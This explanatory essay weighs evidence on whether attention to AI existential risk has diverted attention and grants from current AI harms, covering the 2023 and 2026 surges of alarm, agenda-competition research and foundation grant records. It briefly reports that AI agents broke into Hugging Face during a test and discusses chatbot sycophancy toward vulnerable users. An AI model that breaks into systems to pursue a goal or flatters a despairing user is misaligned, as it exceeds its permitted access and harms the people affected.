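# Has attention to AI existential risk crowded out attention and funding for current AI harms? The evidence since 2020

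## The two concerns and the dispute between them

Public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns current harms and existential risk. Current harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and job loss. For example, facial-recognition software misidentifies people, hiring tools mark down women's résumés, and fraudsters clone voices. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. Many researchers fear that far more capable systems could escape human control or give someone the means of mass killing.

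Since 2023, critics have argued that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to current harms. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, is about cause and effect, so evidence can support or weaken it. A person who thinks extinction is quite likely could still believe it.

### Who works on what

Organisations working on current AI harms existed well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to show through research and art how AI can cause harm. According to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*, she joined President Biden at a closed-door roundtable in June 2023 and brought up the use of facial recognition in policing, education and health care. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who heads the messaging service Signal, co-founded and once directed the AI Now Institute,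 which Low (2023) describes as a research lab for the policy implications of AI. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google dismissed her in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people.

The existential-risk side includes the AI safety research field, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023). The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, both non-profits, published the open letters that brought existential risk to wide public attention.

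The two groups have often talked past each other and sometimes dismissed each other's concerns. Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* excerpts a 2023 Fast Company interview about one such exchange. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone would say this of harms that people already suffer.

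Still, the division into two opposed camps is partly a caricature. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) challenges the stereotypes and finds that both groups distrust technology companies' commitment to responsible AI, want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals. Other people belong to neither group. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) puts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at a third extreme. Like Whittaker, Andreessen dismissed the extinction warnings as unscientific, but he wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could.

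### Cases that fit both definitions

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are hard to assign to either concern. An essay in Noema lists military misuse of AI among the pressing risks that a focus on superintelligence could distract from. But Grunewald observes that researchers on current harms do not concentrate on such weapons, while the Future of Life Institute has given them some attention. The Noema essay also describes a scenario that does not fit neatly under either definition, in which a flawed and not very intelligent system built into nuclear forces behaves unexpectedly and contributes to the deaths of millions.

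Concentration of power raises a similar difficulty. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a preprint that rejects the extinction scenarios, lists it as an observable risk alongside job loss and bias. Grunewald also counts it among the concerns of people who work on current harms, though he calls it somewhat speculative. Both descriptions can be right because they refer to different stages. One can measure today how much computing capacity a few firms control. If a company or government used AI to make its rule permanent, that would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above, even if nobody died.

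Suicides that bereaved families link to chatbots seem to be a current harm, since the victims are identifiable, but the cause is uncertain. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe how fluent conversation leads people to treat a chatbot as a friend or trusted expert. Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when the users are wrong. If a system encourages a despairing person because agreement earned it good ratings in training, it is pursuing something its makers did not intend. Researchers on existential risk expect this fault to become far more dangerous in stronger systems. El Louadi draws the opposite lesson from sycophancy, arguing that a model that defers too much to people is nothing like the cold, goal-driven machine of the extinction scenarios.

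Some remedies also serve both aims. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, point to audits, which can check facial recognition for racial bias and also look for signs that a system might escape control. Grunewald says much the same of audits, liability rules and evaluations, but adds that the best policies for the two dangers will not be identical. How auditing projects are classified can therefore change the totals in a count of grants or hearings.

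Grunewald thinks it is a mistake to contrast present and future risks. He argues that critics of existential risk object because they think the danger is unreal, or that nobody can know whether it is real, not because it is years away. He would rather separate grounded or certain risks from speculative or ambiguous ones. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point, tracing many of the disagreements to the question of how likely AI systems are to become uncontrollable. They also say the two groups differ in values, with one giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens and the other trying to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations.

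Grunewald's distinction describes the people in the dispute better than the usual labels do, but it does not sort the harms cleanly. The damage that AI-written misinformation does to democracy is usually listed as a current harm, yet Grunewald treats its size as an open question. The strength of the evidence also does not settle what deserves attention. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. On his view, a critic who wants to set existential risk aside needs to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just that the evidence for it is thin.

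### Two surges of attention

Attention to existential risk rose steeply between March and May 2023. Grunewald's chronology begins on 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model the public had seen. In an open letter on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. A week later Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for shutting down AI development. Hinton left Google in early May so he could warn about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

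A second surge ran from July to September 2026. In July, according to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, hundreds of OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to achieve a goal in a test. Then Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, and that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September. Politicians began to call for hearings and pauses.

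The second surge had different causes. In 2023 the news was mostly about a product release and a series of warnings. In the 2026 break-in, AI harmed a company in a way that people worried about loss of control had predicted, so an article about it concerns both current harms and existential risk.

### The distraction hypothesis in its proponents' words

Replies to the first surge came within weeks. On 15 May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to "focus our attention on problems of today". The day after the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. These are arguments about priorities. The distraction hypothesis goes further by claiming that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. Its proponents have made this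 claim about three different things.

Most of them are concerned with attention. Grunewald collected many of the best-known statements, including Whittaker's from June 2023: "A fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention". The same month Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, complained that the "sci-fi narrative distracts us from those tractable areas" where work could start immediately. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, took up an older argument that technologists' fixation on an imminent future distracts everyone from the present. Jecker (2024) argued in a peer-reviewed bioethics paper that the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats.

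Fewer critics mention money. Buolamwini did in October 2023, writing that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Bristow and colleagues report that this complaint is common among researchers on current harms, who say funders, regulators and academics are being drawn away. They also note that people on the other side dispute whether the imbalance exists.

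Claims about law and regulation are often the most definite. A June 2023 editorial in Nature said that talk of AI destroying humanity "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now". An article in Scientific American accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Executives also made this argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta builds AI models and had an interest in what regulators examined, so his agreement with the academic critics is weak evidence that they were right.

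Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Newspapers could cover extinction heavily while foundations funded civil-rights groups as before, or a legislature could devote its few AI hearings to catastrophic risk in a year when the press barely mentioned it.

The hypothesis often comes with a further accusation, that the warnings are a form of advertising. In a 2023 post quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, the linguist Emily Bender wrote that "AI bros" shout about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna later argued, Religion News Service reports, that some signatories of the extinction statements were hyping their own products. Big Technology answers that warnings which lead politicians to demand pauses make very poor marketing. This dispute over motives can stay open here, because a warning can displace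 other subjects, or fail to, whether it is sincere or cynical.

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is practically zero will consider any time spent on it wasted, whether or not that time would otherwise have gone to current harms. Data on grants and headlines cannot resolve that objection, because it depends entirely on the size of the risk. The data can only test whether current harms lost attention or funding they would otherwise have had.

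The hypothesis still has supporters. El Louadi repeated it in November 2025 for both policy attention and funding, and he quotes Whittaker as saying that month that "science-fiction scenarios" divert public conversation from the power of three or four companies. The surge of 2026 brought the hypothesis back into the press. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay of 16 September, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), appeared under a summary that calls extinction a fantasy which "distracts from the real damage AI is already doing". Eight days later, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic made the milder point that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe to see the havoc. Bender, quoted in Prospect, objected to how journalists were deciding who counted as an expert. Her complaint is about advocate visibility, the public notice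 that goes to people and organisations known for work on current harms.

No prominent critic from 2023 appears to have publicly withdrawn the claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to a mixed position. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that constant focus on end-of-the-world scenarios "has made the situation worse". But Marcus had also called Coxon's account of the laboratories exaggerated but plausible, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* used his verdict to caution left-leaning readers against reflexively dismissing such warnings.

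### An early attempt to check

For most of 2023, critics asserted that existential risk was a distraction and their opponents replied that there was room for every concern, but neither side offered data. The closest thing Grunewald could find to an explanation of how the distraction would work was an argument in Noema that human attention is limited. On 21 December 2023 he published his own attempt to gather data.

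Grunewald examined five strands of evidence: the policies governments had adopted since the spring, Google searches, the Twitter followers of advocates for work on current harms, grants to those advocates' organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism. A common retort is that nobody accuses people who fear runaway climate change of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald found this unconvincing because few environmentalists care only about present damage, so there is hardly anyone to make the complaint, whereas in AI a large group accepts the current harms and doubts the speculative ones. He looked instead at air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and has arguably received less attention because of climate change. Its share of all deaths had fallen over three decades, but he conceded that this could have happened even if climate change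 had been a distraction.

He called each strand of evidence weak and claimed only that together they gave "some reason to think" that concern about existential risk had not, so far, reduced the attention or resources going to current harms. He also disclosed that he worked in AI governance and stood closer to the existential-risk side. That gave him a stake in the answer and is a reason to check his choice of measures, though he did report some evidence against his conclusion, such as the heavy emphasis on existential risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

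Grunewald ended by doubting that the question was worth much effort, since agreement about the size of the risks would end the dispute over distraction. That seems too quick, because a foundation or a legislator who takes both dangers seriously still has to know whether support for one tends to reduce support for the other. The more serious limitation is that his data end roughly half a year after the first surge. He acknowledged that grantmaking can take many months and that a shift in mood may take even longer to affect funders' priorities.

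## What crowding-out means and what would show it

Crowding-out has occurred if current harms received less money, column space or hearing time in some period than they would have if existential risk had drawn less attention. The loss is the difference between those two amounts. Grant databases and newspaper archives show what current harms actually received, but nobody can directly observe what they would have received otherwise. Most of the difficulty in this dispute comes from estimating that second amount.

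### An example with invented figures

Attention to existential risk has crowded out funding for current harms if that funding is lower than it would have been without the attention. Suppose donors give $40 million a year to work on current harms and $60 million to work on existential risk. Interest in existential risk then surges, and a few years later the figures are $60 million and $240 million. A critic could point out that the share going to current harms has halved, from 40 to 20 per cent, and an opponent could reply that the amount has grown by half. Both are comparing the later year with the earlier one, which doesn't show whether current harms would have received more than $60 million without the surge.

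| Current harms without the surge (B) | Current harms in fact (A) | Effect of the surge |
|---|---|---|
| $80M | $60M | Crowding-out of $20M |
| $60M | $60M | None |
| $45M | $60M | Complementarity worth $15M |

We can't tell from the observed totals which row is right, but it would help to know where the new money came from. If foundations had decided to spend $300 million on AI whatever the topic, any money spent on existential risk was unavailable for current harms. Had existential risk stayed at $60 million, current harms would have received $240 million, which is $180 million more than they did. If the extra money came from donors who would otherwise have spent it on malaria, current harms lost nothing.

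The loss can also be measured per extra dollar that existential risk receives. In the table's top row, existential risk gained $180 million and current harms lost $20 million, a loss of about 11 cents per dollar if the surge caused the whole gain. With the fixed sum, the loss is a full dollar. The distraction hypothesis is true at either rate, but a funder would care a good deal about the difference.

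Some patterns can be mistaken for crowding-out. In the example, funding for current harms grew by 50 per cent and funding for existential risk by 300 per cent, but one field can grow more slowly than another without losing anything to it. A drop in the field's own growth rate is more suggestive of crowding-out, although a recession or a new foundation president could also explain it. Existential risk may also displace subjects unrelated to AI. If a newspaper drops a story about pensions to make room for one about extinction, its coverage of current AI harms is unaffected.

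Complementarity and crowding-out can happen at the same time. A warning about extinction might interest a new donor in AI and, in the same week, lead a television programme to drop a campaigner against facial recognition. Totals for funding or attention show only the net result of the two effects.

### The argument premise by premise

The case for crowding-out needs four premises:

1. Attention to existential risk rose.
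2. Existential risk and current harms draw on a shared pool of money, column space or hearing time.
3. The pool did not grow enough to supply the rise.
4. Current harms, and not some other user of the pool, bore the loss.

If all four hold, current harms received less than they otherwise would have.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention to existential risk rose in 2023 and again in 2026. The other premises need evidence, and the answer can differ for each pool of attention or funding. Space on a front page is fixed, but a billionaire can decide to give more next year. Warnings about existential risk may even enlarge a pool. For example, an editor alarmed by talk of extinction might hire an AI correspondent who then writes about hiring software.

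Attention to extinction risk could displace any topic, not just current AI harms. Suppose a newspaper has to drop one of eight front-page stories to make room for one about extinction, and one of the eight is about biased algorithms. An editor choosing at random would drop the bias story only one time in eight, but an editor who thinks one AI story a day is enough would be much more likely to drop it. The distraction hypothesis therefore needs people to keep something like a separate budget of attention or money for AI, within which its topics compete. Some institutions do work this way, such as a foundation with an AI programme or a committee that has set aside one afternoon for AI.

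### The finite-attention mechanism

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is the most developed defence of the idea that AI risks compete for a shared pool of attention and resources. It argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every danger at once, and funders have to choose. Individual attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. Extinction is so severe that, however unlikely, it can seem to outrank every lesser harm. The essay concludes that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from other AI problems, including privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effect on workers.

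Grunewald read the essay as a defense of subjects outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics. It does defend them, but its list of AI problems shows that it also makes the claim at issue here.

The word "necessarily" is too strong. Because attention is finite, more attention to one problem means less for something else, but the essay does not establish that the something else must be another AI problem. Cue-taking could equally draw people towards AI in general. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they say that talk of rogue superintelligence is useful in one respect, because it draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worry that the tactic may backfire.

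They also claim an asymmetry: giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but "the converse is not true". That does not follow from finite attention, since time spent on bias also takes time away from preventing extinction. Their argument about remedies supports the claim better. Teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots would give some protection against a more capable manipulator later, whereas rules written for superintelligence may do little for present problems and could hinder work on them. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system off the internet, but they might also make models harder to inspect and strengthen monopolies. If so, laws poorly suited to current harms could set back efforts to address them, even if nobody spent less time on those efforts. Counting hearings or articles would not detect this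 effect.

### The "Distraction Argument" as philosophers reconstruct it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) puts the critics' case into formal premises, drawing mainly on journalism and blog posts. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that do not yet exist. A further premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from current harms.

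For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in debates about their own industries without extinction warnings, and usually played risks down. They find little sign of the alleged pattern in company framing or legislation. They judge the argument's claims "largely unsupported", but accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias and toxicity from training data might be a priority for someone worried about current systems and look useless to someone worried about extinction.

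The causal question is the right one to ask, and critics have seldom answered it. But the reconstructed argument has no premise saying that the two causes draw on a shared pool of attention or resources. Swoboda and colleagues address finite attention only in their evaluation, where they reply that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum", meaning that one side can gain without the other losing. That is true, but crowding-out requires only that some important pools be close to zero-sum, and they do not examine any particular pool. They discuss the Noema essay under a different argument, about humanity's chances to intervene before a superintelligence becomes dangerous.

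The paper relies on Grunewald's post for its evidence that attention to existential risk can raise attention to other dangers, and that interest in and funding for AI ethics held up. Citing the post and the paper as two separate findings against the distraction hypothesis therefore counts much of the same evidence twice. The paper adds some examples of its own, mostly from American legislation. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

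### Common causes, delays and a better test

ChatGPT's release is the obvious common cause of rising attention to both concerns, and it can hide crowding-out as easily as it can make the two look complementary when they aren't. Suppose the release alone would have raised coverage of current harms from 100 to 300 articles a month, but extinction stories took the place of 50 of those articles. An archive search would find 250 articles a month on current harms. Since coverage of both concerns rose in the same months, they would look complementary even though one had crowded out some coverage of the other.

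Measuring each topic's share of coverage instead of its volume produces the opposite error. If a researcher divides AI coverage into current harms and existential risk, one share can rise only when the other falls, so the two appear to compete even if no editor dropped a story. Researchers can try to control for general interest in AI, which may raise coverage of both topics. But extinction warnings may also raise that interest, and controlling for it would then hide one way they could have increased attention to current harms.

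Delays also make crowding-out harder to detect. An editor can drop a story within the hour, but a foundation that awarded a three-year grant in 2022 will still be paying it out in 2024, even if its trustees' priorities have changed. Disbursements therefore respond more slowly than awards. A study that ends too early will miss the effect, but over several years other causes can also change attention and funding.

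The best available substitute for a counterfactual is a comparison group. For example, ten foundations might each spend $10 million a year on current harms, and five of them might then become interested in existential risk for reasons unconnected with their existing work, perhaps because a trustee read a persuasive book. If those five now spend $12 million each on current harms and the other five spend $15 million each, the estimated loss is $3 million for each foundation that became interested in existential risk, even though all ten increased their spending. This estimate assumes that spending in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also assumes that the second group did not raise its spending to fill a gap left by the first. If it did, the loss to the field as a whole would be smaller.

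Internal documents would also be useful evidence. A memo showing that a foundation closed its programme on algorithmic discrimination to pay for work on extinction risk would establish crowding-out at that foundation, though not at others.

### Competition on the public agenda

The idea that public issues compete is much older than the dispute over AI. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) proposed a zero-sum theory in which a new issue gains public attention only by taking it from others. Interest groups raise issues, news media select among them, audiences notice some, individual policymakers take up fewer, and government budgets pay for fewer still. An American network newscast of the time fitted 12 to 15 stories into about 22 minutes. Survey respondents who could list as many important issues as they liked named, on average, no more than four or five.

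The theory separates individual attention from institutional attention. Zhu distinguishes a policymaker's own priorities from those of the whole body, best measured by its budget. A legislator can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but her committee may have only one free date for a hearing. Survey experiments on AI risk measure individuals' worry, so finding that people can hold both concerns at once does not show what the committee will do. Likewise, a crowded hearing schedule does not show that anyone has stopped caring about either issue.

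Zhu tested the theory on the three issues most salient to Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He took 16 national polls on the most important problem facing the country and counted stories on the front page of the New York Times and on three networks' evening news over 48 weeks. With a single rival issue, his model can be written

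ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

where P is the proportion of the public naming the issue and ΔP is the change in it. M is the previous week's coverage of the issue, Q is the proportion naming the rival, and N is the rival's coverage. The term with b represents people whom coverage recruits from the rival, and the term with c represents people who defect to it.

The deficit and the war took supporters from each other to roughly the same degree. The deficit gained supporters during the government shutdown of October 1990, and the war gained them after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as allied forces gathered. But news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters speculating about the economic consequences.

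Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive and called competition the norm. That overstates the result, because only the two between the deficit and the war were both competitive and statistically significant. Two others were significant in the opposite direction. The poll question also creates some competition, because a respondent who names the war as the most important problem can't also name the deficit. Zhu had only 16 actual poll readings and estimated the rest of his 48 weekly figures.

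The recession is the closest of the three to the AI case, because the same news story could raise both subjects. Zhu also cites a study in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Connected topics may therefore reinforce each other more often than unconnected ones do. Three decades later, *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) still described it as unsettled whether public issues mainly compete or cooperate.

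### Worry during the pandemic

According to the related "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber has championed, people who become more afraid of one threat become less afraid of others. COVID-19 provided a test because it was a frightening new danger that arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to most existing threats.

Worry about climate change largely persisted through the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that their concern had diminished. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) used a long-running household panel and found that Germans grew more anxious about health and the economy but no less concerned about the climate. Their environmental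 concern may even have increased for a time.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, 2020) reported preliminary results in which attention to climate change and terrorism fell as COVID-19 took over, but worry about them did not. If AI works the same way, extinction warnings could make people talk less about AI bias for a while without reducing the worry about it that they report in polls.

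These studies also have a counterfactual problem, because a before-and-after survey cannot rule out that climate concern would have risen further in 2020 without the pandemic. Steady concern is therefore compatible with some crowding-out, but it is evidence against a strict version of the theory in which a large new fear must drive out old ones. The pandemic was also a far greater shock to ordinary people than anything said about AI in 2023. Since climate concern held steady through it, an open letter about AI is unlikely to have exhausted people's capacity for worry.

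### Disaster appeals and other giving

Studies of charity are closer to the dispute over grants and better designed. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) examines whether big disaster appeals take money from other charities. It uses records of every gift made from accounts that British donors pay into before distributing the money among charities. According to Civil Society's *Large fundraising appeals do not 'cannibalise' other donations, according to new study*, the data covered 107,559 account holders and six appeals between June 2009 and July 2014, each with effects lasting about 20 weeks.

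Gifts to the appeals rose and did not later fall below normal. Gifts to other charities also rose at first and then dipped, because donors had brought forward money they would have given anyway. Over the 20 weeks, the other charities neither gained nor lost. A researcher would have reported complementarity from the early weeks alone and crowding-out from the later weeks alone.

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in the United States between 2002 and 2017. Because tornadoes strike unpredictably, places with a deadly one nearby can be credibly compared with places without one. They used tax records to study donors who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. For every death, these donors gave about $2.2 million more to charity in total. If they had only moved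 money between causes, the total would not have changed. Charities in the donors' own areas, which might have lost donations, had no significant fall in income.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $1.09 million and a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to more than $4 million. The result rules out complete displacement but not a partial loss. In an earlier draft, Deryugina and Marx reported that their data excluded a loss of more than 16 cents for each new dollar. A loss of 11 cents, as in the top row of the table above, would be within that limit.

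Other research suggests that one cause can draw donations away from another. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 per cent in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8 per cent. Some of those political donations may only have been postponed, as the British accounts suggest. Deryugina and Marx note that many laboratory experiments also find that one charity draws donations from another, but they quote a 2019 review that called the evidence "decidedly mixed".

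So it is a poor default to assume that the public donates a fixed total, but this is less clear for foundations. The tornado study measured individuals, who can give more after a disaster by spending less on themselves. A programme officer with an annual budget for technology cannot do that, so if she takes up existential risk, the money may have to come from the grants she already makes. Disasters are also brief and have visible victims, whereas advocates of work on existential risk are running a long campaign about a contested danger, aimed partly at professional funders.

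### Climate change and air pollution

Grunewald's comparison with air pollution is hard to read as evidence for either side. He cites a fall in air pollution's share of deaths, which occurred worldwide and in richer countries but not in low-income and lower-middle-income ones. He also quotes Santosh Harish, who thinks that rich countries took up climate change only after bringing air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

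If Harish is right about the order of events, rich countries had less to lose from a shift in attention then than critics of the focus on existential risk believe they have now. Bias, fraud and surveillance were still largely unsolved when the extinction warnings came in 2023. Mortality is also an indirect measure of attention, because rising incomes and cleaner cooking fuels save lives even if officials and donors neglect the problem.

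Swoboda and colleagues say it was natural for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain to emphasise existential risk, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. That may justify the agenda, but it does not show that current harms lost nothing by it. They lost something if the government would otherwise have held a summit on AI in general, but not if it would have held no summit at all.

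The comparison is most useful for thinking about remedies. Closing a coal plant cuts both carbon dioxide and soot, so it helps with climate change and air pollution even if officials had only one of them in mind. AI audits don't provide a double benefit as automatically, because an audit for racial bias and a test for whether a model would copy itself to another server require different skills. An auditor with a fixed budget may have to choose between them.

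## Grants for work on current AI harms

Several large American foundations fund independent work on current AI harms and publish their grants. Grunewald's evidence on funding, collected in late 2023, was a table of eleven grants from two of them, Ford and MacArthur, to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People, a communications group concerned with how technology harms Black people. He concluded that such organisations did not seem to find fundraising any harder than before existential risk became prominent. The funders' records, which now cover almost three more years, support his conclusion for 2023, though they show that some of his figures were wrong. They also show smaller awards to the same three groups since then.

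### Checking and extending Grunewald's table

The League received its grants through fiscal sponsors, as did DAIR in its early years. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and manages money for a project. The League has had at least four, so a search under its own name can miss much of its funding. The MacArthur Foundation lists its awards to the League on its pages for the sponsors, *YarnLabs*, *Code for Science and Society* and *Allied Media Projects*. The foundation has separate pages for *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* and *AI for the People*.

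The Ford Foundation gives each grant its own page. Five pages are titled *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*, and two are titled *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (DAIR). A later grant to DAIR is titled *General Support*, and one to AI for the People is titled *General support for continuing and deepening leadership*.

The table combines these records with Grunewald's. It omits three early MacArthur awards of $45,000 or less.

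| Recipient | Funder | Approved | Amount | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | June 2019 | $212,000 | 1 year | $212,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | April 2020 | $121,330 | 1 year | $121,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | May 2021 | $570,000 | 5 years | $114,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,330,000 | 3 years | $443,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $500,000 (original) | 2 years | $250,000 |
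| | Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $710,144 | 2 years | $355,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2026 | $500,000 | 2 years | $250,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | October 2021 | $1,000,000 | 2½ years | $400,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | $500,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,100,000 | 2 years | $550,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $1,250,000 (original) | about 2¾ years | $455,000 |
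| | Ford Foundation | April 2025 | $1,250,000 | 1¾ years | $714,000 |
| AI for the People | Ford Foundation | May 2021 | $300,000 | 2 years | $150,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2021 | $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $350,000 | 2 years | $175,000 |

Most of Grunewald's entries match the funders' own. He listed Ford's 2020 grant to the League as $0.20 million, but Ford lists $121,330, and the reason for the difference is unclear. He also listed Ford's first grant to DAIR as lasting three years, but it lasted two and a half. The shorter term raises the grant's annual value from $333,000 to $400,000, which makes the later increase smaller. His largest omission was MacArthur's 2023 award to DAIR, which would have supported his argument.

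The amount of that award is also the hardest to establish. MacArthur now lists its 2023 awards as $450,000 for DAIR and $250,000 for the League. But *Code for Science and Society*, a page on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch, cited MacArthur's own page and gave them as $1.25 million and $500,000. MacArthur has since added 2025 awards of $800,000 to DAIR and $250,000 to the League. For each group, the 2023 and 2025 awards MacArthur now lists add up exactly to the InfluenceWatch figure.

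Most likely, both projects left their sponsor, Code for Science and Society, and MacArthur re-entered the unspent balance under the new recipient. MacArthur does not say so, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If so, counting the 2025 entries as new grants on top of the original 2023 amounts overstates MacArthur's giving by $1.05 million. The table therefore shows the original amounts. DAIR's term of about two and three-quarter years assumes that the second period MacArthur now lists began as soon as the first ended.

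Ford's October 2025 grant of $710,144 to the League might also include money transferred from the 2023 grant, since the sum is oddly precise and the League had changed sponsor by then. If the League was spending the 2023 grant evenly, it had about $370,000 left in September 2025, so only about $340,000 of the October grant would be new.

### What a grant is worth per year

Dividing each grant by its length in years makes grants of different lengths comparable. Ford's 2021 grant to the League was $570,000 over five years, or about $0.11 million a year. Its August 2023 grant was $1.33 million over three years, or about $0.44 million a year. The second grant was a little over twice as large in total, but almost four times as large per year.

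The two grants overlapped from July 2023 to March 2026, which put Ford's support for the League at about $0.56 million a year, nearly five times its level over the previous two years. The increase was smaller relative to 2019, the first year, for which Ford gave $212,000. Support during the overlap was 2.6 times that amount.

Annualised figures are averages based on awards. They only approximate disbursements, because foundations often pay in unequal instalments and neither database lists payment dates.

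Ford labelled its 2021 grants to the League and DAIR "Social Bond", meaning they came from the $1 billion it borrowed in 2020 to increase its giving during the pandemic. That money was temporary, but Ford later renewed its support for both organisations from its regular budget, at higher annual rates.

Since then, changes in funding have been mixed. Ford's annual rate for DAIR has risen with every grant, from $0.40 million to $0.55 million to $0.71 million. MacArthur's fell from $0.50 million to about $0.45 million, and its 2026 award to the League pays the same $250,000 a year as the previous one, which is worth less after inflation. Since July 2026, the League has had only one current Ford grant in the table, approved in October 2025. It is worth about $0.36 million a year, roughly a third less than Ford's annual support during the overlap.

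Foundations tend to renew grants in rounds, so it is better to compare rounds than single years. None of the awards in the table dates from 2022 or 2024, so a year-by-year comparison would misleadingly show a boom in 2023 and a collapse in 2024. The three organisations received awards of $3.07 million in 2021 and $4.53 million in 2023, but only $2.46 million in 2025 and 2026 so far. Humanity AI, a joint fund to which both foundations belong, also awarded DAIR $500,000 in 2026, which brings the latest round to $2.96 million.

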